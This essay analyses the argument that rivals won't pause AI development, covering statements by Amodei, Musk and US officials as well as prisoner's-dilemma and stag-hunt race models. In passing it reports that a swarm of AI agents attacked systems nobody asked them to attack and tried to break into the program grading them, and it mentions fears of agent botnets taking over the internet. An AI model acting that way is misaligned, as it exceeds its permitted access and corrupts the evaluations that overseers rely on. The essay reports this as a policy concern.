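# "Our adversaries won't pause": when the argument against slowing AI development holds

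## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to hold?

"Our adversaries won't pause" is a common reply to proposals for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is that we should not slow down because our rival won't, and we would only give them the lead. The speaker is usually American and the rival is usually China, but AI companies reason about one another in the same way. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing agreement among industry leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary, and a belief that no company can risk slowing down alone.

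Restraint means any deliberate slowing or limiting of a technology, from a two-week delay before a release to a worldwide halt. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train these models by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, and the computing capacity this takes is called "compute". A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of its rival's, usually measured in months.

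### The fears on each side

The basic case for slowing AI development is that safety work takes time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that if developers do not have enough time at each stage to ensure that the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity, then at some stage they will fail. He is concerned about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop.

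Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also counts misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, among the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments in 2026 persuaded him that the industry has to slow down. AI systems had begun to help build their successors faster, and a swarm of agents at OpenAI, a rival company, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent getting models to behave as their makers intend could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers.

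Others have more ordinary reasons, such as lost jobs, inequality and the electricity that data centres use. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists these and cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter with a narrower request, which a person could support without having decided that AI should be slowed. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026).

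The case against slowing AI development draws on the fear that a rival will take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but reconstructs the argument for it with some care. On this argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field, may be feasible soon and would automate most labour, including research. The resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority, giving whoever controlled the systems a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If an authoritarian state held that advantage, its domination might never end.

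One can fear a rival's lead without believing it would be decisive. *AI Race*, which Prasad and Welch wrote after the 2023 call for a six-month pause, compares AI to the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War, which had no finish line and in which each side had to keep up at every moment. They worry that China might attack Taiwan if its leaders saw that they had drawn level with the United States and did not expect this to last. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 give another reason to fear a rival's lead, which is that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

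### The argument as premises and conclusion

Written out, with "we" for whichever country or company is considering restraint, the argument runs as follows.

1. If we slow down, the rival will go on at about the same speed (the response condition).
2. The restraint proposed would use up enough of our lead to matter (the lead condition).
3. Falling behind would be worse than the harm that the restraint would prevent (the stakes condition).
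4. No agreement, verification or control on the rival would do the job at lower cost (the alternatives condition).
5. Therefore we should not slow down.

If we add the modest assumption that we should not choose a course that leaves us worse off, the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the four conditions must accept the conclusion. But its validity does not show that the conditions are true of China or AI. The response and lead conditions are factual claims, and the stakes condition combines a factual claim with a value judgement. If any of the four is false, the argument does not support its conclusion, though the conclusion might still be right for some other reason.

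Most speakers state only the response condition. The alternatives condition is the easiest to leave out, but without it the other conditions show at most that we should not slow down *alone*.

The argument is also for a weaker claim than a case for racing, since someone can refuse to slow down without wanting to speed up. Racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, means acting mainly to reach AGI before others, and it includes efforts to slow competitors. Their reconstruction includes the assumption that some other actor is racing or probably will. This is easy to confuse with the response condition, but a rival could be racing today and still slow down if we did.

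### One phrase, three claims

"China won't pause" can mean that China will keep developing AI whatever we do. On this reading the response condition is plainly true, but the claim about another government's future choices is a strong one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race no matter what, since they think no real opponent is like that. Carlsmith is less sure, because an actor who does not believe in the danger may rush ahead regardless and may not even want an arrangement in which everyone slows down.

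"Our adversaries won't pause" can also mean that China will continue unless we offer it something. Goldstein and Salib (2026) hold a version of this view in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They expect China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place, and they conclude that the United States needs leverage, which they would get by threatening to throttle trade. If they are right that China's refusal depends on the terms, showing that it would not stop without getting something in return does not settle which terms it would accept.

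Or the speaker may mean that China would promise to stop and then cheat. The problem then is detection, and any remedy lies in inspections and the ability to respond to a breach. Someone with this worry would not object to a treaty that would catch cheating. Evidence that China would cheat is not evidence that it would refuse to sign, or the reverse, because a government that intends to cheat may be eager to sign.

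### Restraint of what kind?

Proposals differ in whom they bind. Under unilateral restraint, only one side holds back. Under conditional restraint, one side holds back only if the other does too. Under verified restraint, both sides hold back and each can check on the other. Proposals also differ in what they limit. A pause halts the training of more capable models, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing slows capability gains without stopping development. AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A testing duty requires developers to examine a model before they release it. Amodei has proposed one that could let the authorities block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).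 Export controls are an odd case because they restrain our own sellers to hold back the rival.

What an objector would have to show changes with the proposal:

| Proposal | The objection succeeds only if |
|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | the rival goes on and gains enough before we resume |
| Conditional pause | the rival refuses, or we cannot tell whether it has stopped |
| Verified pause | the rival refuses to sign, or can cheat in spite of the checks |
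| Testing duty | the tests cost enough time or money to use up a lead that matters |
| Export control | the rival can obtain the product elsewhere |

Suppose somebody proposes a treaty under which the United States and China both stop training models above a certain size, with inspectors in both countries' data centres. An opponent replies that if America stopped, China would race ahead. That may well be true if America stopped alone, but it has no bearing on the treaty, under which America stops only while China does too. To attack the treaty, the opponent would have to argue that China would not sign it or that the inspectors would miss a secret project.

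Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, consists almost entirely of this mistake. A supporter proposes a bilateral, enforceable agreement, and the opponent replies that a unilateral pause would let China win. The supporter then suggests better objections: China might not agree, it might sign and defect, or a pause might forfeit the benefits of AI (an objection that would apply even without a rival). The opponent returns to the unilateral pause every time. Alexander wrote both parts and favours one, so the dialogue isn't evidence of how often real opponents argue this way. But the confusion is real, and Alexander supports his remark that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause by quoting prominent advocates, including the activist group Pause AI, which mainly asks for an international treaty that China would have to sign.

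"Almost nobody" is a slight overstatement. The researcher Geoffrey Irving, replying to another of Alexander's posts, defends a pause that a single company begins by itself. In his plan (Irving 2026, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*), the company's staff work on safety and products during the pause, and it resumes training if the others do not follow. He adds that a conditional promise is not always easier for a company to make, because keeping it means acting on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants something similar between states. He would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly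 as possible without losing. The response condition does bear on these plans, but if it is true, they give up only the part of the lead lost during the trial period, which is much less than an open-ended halt would give up.

The distinction also explains how one person can use the argument and still advocate restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but proposes testing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. These positions are consistent if a pause would give up the lead and the other measures would not.

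### What evidence would bear on each condition

**The response condition** concerns what a rival would do in circumstances that have not arisen, so the evidence for it must be indirect. That evidence includes a government's spending, its public statements, its conduct in negotiations and its reaction to earlier American restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the rival's response depends partly on our own conduct, since a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary. This is a reason not to treat the rival's present speed as proof of what it would do if we slowed.

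**The lead condition** depends on three measurable things: the size of the lead, the delay a given measure would cause, and how quickly leads disappear anyway. The delay depends heavily on the kind of restraint. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimates that the disclosure and testing rules then under debate would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of rules perhaps another 1%. Together they would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8 to 1. This estimate is rough, and it would not apply to a rule that held back a finished model for months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could cover, so he puts his hopes in an international deal.

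Leads also shrink through spillover, in which one developer's progress speeds up others through publication, copying, staff moves or theft. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the example of OpenAI's o1, which showed in September 2024 that a model could gain new abilities by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully. If spillover is strong, a leader that slows down loses less than it seems to, because part of its followers' speed comes from its own progress.

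**The stakes condition** requires comparing two dangers, so one would need to estimate how likely haste is to end in catastrophe and what a rival could do with a lead of a given size. The second estimate depends on whether a small lead is enough for domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that it may not be. If AI progress is divided into numbered levels, an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Prasad and Welch would answer that even a brief lag can tempt an enemy into war. The comparison also depends on values, because it involves weighing permanent dictatorship against human extinction. Carlsmith takes extinction very seriously but doubts that one can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarianism, and he complains that people discussing AI safety have been too unwilling to admit the trade-off.

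**The alternatives condition** calls for evidence about treaties, inspections, export controls and threats, and about the downsides of each. Verification looks promising for the physical side of AI because, as Carlsmith points out, the most advanced chips depend on a handful of firms and frontier training needs large data centres that use a lot of power. Algorithms are much harder to monitor. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, although he expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause. He guesses that a large coalition could maintain a pause for at least a few years, but that verified pauses lasting decades may prove impossible.

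## Who uses the argument against slowing AI?

Since 2023, company heads, members of Congress and a president have used the argument to oppose restraints ranging from a six-month halt in training to state laws on chatbots. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made it at greater length than most of them. In September 2026 he also became one of the most prominent people asking the industry to slow down.

### The 2023 letter

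In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's week-old newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It did not explain how to bring Chinese laboratories into the pause.

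Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause because he thought it would benefit China. His objection applies to a pause by American companies alone. That was probably the most anyone could have achieved in the spring of 2023, but the signatories had asked all AI labs to pause. Bill Gates came closer to addressing their proposal when he asked who was supposed to stop and whether every country would agree.

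No leading laboratory paused. In July 2023, within four months of signing the letter calling for a pause, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He was now making the argument himself, with other developers in general as the rival. Amodei also objected to a pause in 2023, but not because of rivals. He has since written that trying to learn about the dangers from the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

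Others used the argument against regulation in general. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 essay against AI safety rules, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* pairs this with a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Wang argued for racing, telling the new president that America must win "the AI War" and offering a five-point plan for doing so.

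### State laws in 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban said that fifty different rulebooks would hold American companies back and help China. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1.

In November Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, and he complained about the prospect of fifty new sets of state regulations. Within hours he softened the prediction, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". Trump wrote the same month that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the state rules. On 11 December he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

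The state laws at issue were much milder than a pause. Many dealt with faked images, automated hiring or chatbots that talk to children, and would not have delayed the training of any frontier model. A few did address frontier developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires them to publish their safety frameworks. The supporters' better argument was that many small, inconsistent duties add up. But that is an argument for a single set of national rules, which could be stricter than any state's.

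Amodei took a middle position in a *New York Times* article that June. He sympathised with the worry that a patchwork of state laws might weaken America against China, but called the ten-year ban far too blunt and asked for a national transparency standard instead.

### Amodei in January 2026

Amodei gave one of the fullest statements of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He held that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that building powerful AI takes little beyond the right data and a great deal of computation, so if one company held back, others would get there almost as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable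 and nobody has a way to enforce a pause.

This covers two of the four conditions, response and alternatives. Unlike Schmidt, Amodei also addressed the case in which all the democracies act together. He left room for slowing slightly, since democracies could deny autocracies the chips they need and then use part of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

He had explained his reasoning in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. If the United States is two years ahead, it can perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries are level, the United States has to fear both that China's systems are unsafe and that China will use them to dominate, and he saw no good options in that position.

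Some people doubted that the United States needed China's cooperation to slow down. In mid-2026 a newsletter post, *America First*, discussed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier and asked whether the United States could slow down alone, on the premise that only one country could produce a frontier model. The need for a global agreement rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States, so people who think China can't do that have no reason to use the argument, even against a unilateral slowdown.

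### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, at the end of a week in which Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI might lead to human extinction. He was worried about AI's growing part in its own development and about the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

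By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Amodei laid out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
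2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He notes that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach arrangements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

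Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require it of other laboratories. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), a French translation with commentary, describes this as the first time a laboratory had promised unilateral measures, and calls the measures modest.

The argument about rivals limits the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage and summarises the rule Amodei draws from it, which is that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks this would be a "grave danger" in two ways. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they escaped those risks, they could dominate the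 democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The other half of the plan was to enlarge the American lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his estimate that such measures, if well executed, would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

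Puel reads the essay as a change of doctrine, and in one respect it was. In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, and in September he was asking for one, or at least for something more than the slight moderation he had allowed before. But he still expected China to carry on and, as in the 2025 interview, treated the American lead as time that could be spent on safety. On this view, export controls add to that time and pacing uses it up.

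Amodei can accept the argument against a unilateral pause and reject it against pacing, because an open-ended halt eventually uses up any lead, while a slowdown with a limit need not. His limit is generous, though, because slowing by the whole lead would bring the two countries level, a situation he told ChinaTalk had no good options. By his own reasoning, the democracies ought to slow by much less than his limit allows.

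### The replies

Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, reported for NPR that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both wrote the same day that they agreed with Amodei's concerns. Altman also told *Fortune* that he would not take OpenAI public before 2027 because of safety concerns, and that the company's leaders had discussed pausing tests to make the technology safer. Agreeing with Amodei's concerns did not commit them to his three steps, but the heads of three competing companies had now said publicly that the danger was serious, which gave each less reason to fear that the others would rush ahead.

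The politicians were mostly against it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on CNN on 13 September that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", and that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. He preferred that the companies take the lead on safety. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him urging resistance to "some sort of emergency moratorium". Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, but Johnson's remark about hasty regulation does bear on the plan, since the second step needs the government's help.

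The same day, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He also said guardrails were possible. In Duster's account, he gave no opinion on whether China would slow down too. He was relying on the most extreme form of the stakes condition and on a low estimate of the danger.

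David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead". He wrote that he supported their decision to be responsible if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He also suspected a selfish motive, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability. Sacks's reply is hard to reconcile with Johnson's. If slowing down would hand the race to China, it would do so whether Congress ordered the slowdown or America's leading laboratories chose it, as Sacks had just invited them to do.

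Before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported on 9 September in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Amodei cited Bessent with approval in the essay, so the two men agreed about the danger of a Chinese lead. After it appeared, Bessent said in an interview published on 3 October that the laboratories must own their risks and that alarmism without solutions was not leadership (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He also said that the United States would propose an emergency notification system for AI to China (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Axios).

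Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, written for the British magazine UnHerd, used the argument against pacing itself and thought Trump's instinct correct. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education, agreed with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thought Amodei was vague about what a "lead" consists of, since a country might have the best model and still have fewer factories, less energy or a worse army. He also complained that Amodei describes AI as liable to escape human control, but as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei's first worry is that the Chinese projects would run the alignment risks.

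China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as further evidence that America wants technological hegemony. But the same argument could be heard among Chinese engineers, with the roles reversed. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post the day after Amodei's essay that he expected AI to match his skill at specialised programming within a year. He said he kept working on AI because other companies' models would develop anyway, even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training. He added that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

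### The accord and "Part 2"

On 13 September Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. On 29 September the White House published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, Amodei writes, recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration evidently did not think that the rivalry with China ruled out all oversight, and evaluators inside a company need not slow it much.

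Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons why it would be undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. (If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop.) But he thought the industry now had to slow down enough to steer. He proposed legislation on five principles:

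- risk assessments
- mandatory testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- pacing, with safety checkpoints that govern how fast development proceeds

Anthropic also took steps of its own, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported in *不單方暫停AI 阿莫代：除非中國也停*. It postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also began a trial of a 14-day wait before using any new model to help develop later ones.

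The wait slows development only a little at present. If each generation of models takes 100 days to help produce the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 14%. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would double it, so the rule slows development most in the runaway case that worries Amodei. The six weeks would be nearly a quarter of a six-month lead if the whole American industry lost them. If Anthropic acted alone, it would mostly lose ground to OpenAI and Google, and the country's lead over China would shrink by no more than Anthropic's lead over the other American companies.

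Amodei argues that a company can gain something by going first, through what he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, people who join because of it tell the employers they turned down. Those employers then become much more interested in the practice, he says, almost without fail. He therefore denies the response condition for American competitors, because he expects them to change their behaviour when Anthropic changes its own. He offers no comparable mechanism for China, where the government does not have to compete with Anthropic for staff. He supports the recruitment story only with his own account, and a practice that helps a company hire may be easier to copy than one that delays its next model.

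### The statement of 6 December

On 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that if a truly global and verifiable pause that included China were available, "we should do it". He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but thought it was worth trying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The post could be read as supporting or opposing a pause. Reuters stressed in its headline that the United States should pause only if China does, while Betz (2026) led the Fox Business report, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, with Amodei's support for a pause.

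Amodei thought a global slowdown was more realistic than a global pause. In his account, democracies would restrain themselves and hold China back through export controls, better lab security and action against distillation. China would also slow somewhat on its own, because the Communist Party sees AI as a threat to its power. This is a change from January, when he wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going. According to Reuters, he estimated that a global pause would give at least an extra year or two for safety research, but 林 reports that this estimate was for the controls and limited agreements. If 林 is right, Amodei expects the slowdown alone to gain the time he asked for in September.

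The post also addressed critics at home. 林 reports Charlie Bullock's complaint that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the proposals in Amodei's essay. A leaked internal draft of a federal AI safety bill, dated October, also drew criticism. It would have broadly overridden state AI laws. Amodei, who had opposed the ten-year ban in 2025, admitted that he had not read the draft closely, took responsibility for it, and said that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed.

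His statements that a pause is "undesirable" and that "we should do it" came six days apart. He may have meant two different pauses, one without China and one with it. A verified pause that included China would remove only the first of the three reasons he gave in November, the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. The benefits of AI would still be delayed, and he would presumably still believe that companies can build it safely. Since he would accept that pause anyway, fear of a rival seems to be his main reason for refusing one now.

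## Is racing the rational choice when a rival will not stop?

Amodei held in December that the United States should pause if China does but should not pause alone. In game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, the standard model of this preference is the stag hunt. People who say that a rival forces us to race usually have a different model in mind, the prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the best choice in both games if the rival is certain to race, but the best choice can differ between them if the rival might stop.

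### Three games

Imagine two countries that each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each pair of numbers in the table below shows how good a result is for us and then for the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to represent the view of people who favour racing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
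| **We race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, racing gives us a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing gives us 2 instead of 0. The rival reasons the same way, so each side gets 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. "They will race, so we must" is true here, but the rival's choice doesn't affect ours, because we would also race against a rival who stopped. Someone who says that America would gladly stop if China did is therefore not describing a prisoner's dilemma.

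Now suppose that mutual restraint is worth more to each side than racing ahead alone, perhaps because racing is dangerous even for the winner. To represent this, we can swap the 3s and the 4s:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, which some of the papers below call a trust dilemma or a coordination game. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) retells the Rousseau story behind the name, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If the rival holds back, we should too, and if the rival races, we should race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

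The argument "They will race, so we must" now depends on how likely the rival is to race. If we think the rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q to us and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above two-thirds. If q is 60%, we should race, although both sides would prefer that nobody did.

The required confidence depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With those numbers it's worth holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will do the same. (The table in their paper has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, but their text is clear.)

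Babic and Wong think that US-China competition over AI is a stag hunt, because of the gains from trade and the danger that mistrust will lead to escalation or reckless use of AI. Those gains are real, but someone who fears military domination could accept all of them and still think that their country would do better by racing ahead alone.

In the game of chicken, "they will race, so we must" is false. Babic and Wong illustrate the game with the two teenagers who drive towards a cliff in *Rebel Without a Cause*. If mutual racing were the worst result of all, say −5 for each side, we should hold back against a rival who was certain to race, because losing would be better than both sides racing.

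The argument holds only if racing against a rival is better for us than letting the rival win. If we would also rather race while the rival holds back than have both sides hold back, we are in a prisoner's dilemma. If not, we are in a stag hunt.

### Where the race models began

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) largely began the formal study of AI races. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

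A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. In return it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with n equally placed teams is one case in n. The gain and the cost balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). (If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.)

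With two fully hostile teams (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams that are half as hostile. Disaster also becomes less likely as μ rises, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, or if both learn each other's as well. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result with a later model. Rivals who learn that they are close become more reckless, but rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, so openness can increase or reduce the danger.

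Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is already in the race and model only how careful each team chooses to be. They also assume that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Their model explains how fear of a rival erodes caution, but it does not show whether a country should stop.

### Does our racing add to the danger?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline speed and an accelerated programme that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one country will be first to build AGI. It gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that stays at baseline is first with probability x, which is less than a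 half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or great-power conflict.

To see how it works, let A be 100, B be 0 and x be 0.3. Our own payoffs are then:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **We stay at baseline** | 50 | 30 − c |
| **We accelerate** | 70 − c | 50 − c |

If the rival stays at baseline, we gain 20 and lose c by accelerating. If c is below 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is above 20, it is a stag hunt. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. Which game it is therefore depends on how large people think the danger is, and two governments could disagree about that even if they agreed about everything else.

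If the rival accelerates, we bear the cost of the danger, c, whether or not we accelerate too, so accelerating is better for us by 20 however large c is. The argument about rivals holds in this model because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country does all the damage that two could do. They acknowledge that changing this assumption might change the strategies. If a second accelerating country added more than 20 to the cost, we would do better to stay at baseline even if the rival accelerated.

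Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds the strongest formal case for racing on the fact that a catastrophe would harm everyone. He models AGI as an investment that each player can make at any time. Uncertainty about an investment is ordinarily a reason to wait, since waiting may show whether it will fail. But if a failure would ruin everyone, the player who waits also suffers from the other's mistake. The loss from a catastrophe is the same for every player, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which rational players deploy AGI even though its expected value, counting the risk, is negative. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because a worse catastrophe makes deployment less valuable without giving either player more reason to wait. He concludes that smaller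 disasters, or "warning shots", would not stop the race either.

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the second mover faces the same risk of ruin whatever it does. He also starts from a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default", and uses this to explain why his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, who consider countries that have yet to choose. So Tan's model shows what follows if the response condition is true and our own racing adds no danger, but not whether either is true. Even under these assumptions, he doesn't recommend resignation. He calculates that the region would close if the law made a reckless deployer liable for twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player, or if the winner had to share enough of the prize.

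Our own racing probably adds to the danger. Two hurried projects give two chances for something to go wrong, and a leader's progress speeds up its followers through spillover. But if we would probably lose the race by slowing down, and the danger depends on how careless the winner is, most of the danger would remain. The main difference between these models is how much of it we can remove by slowing down alone.

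### How bad must a disaster be?

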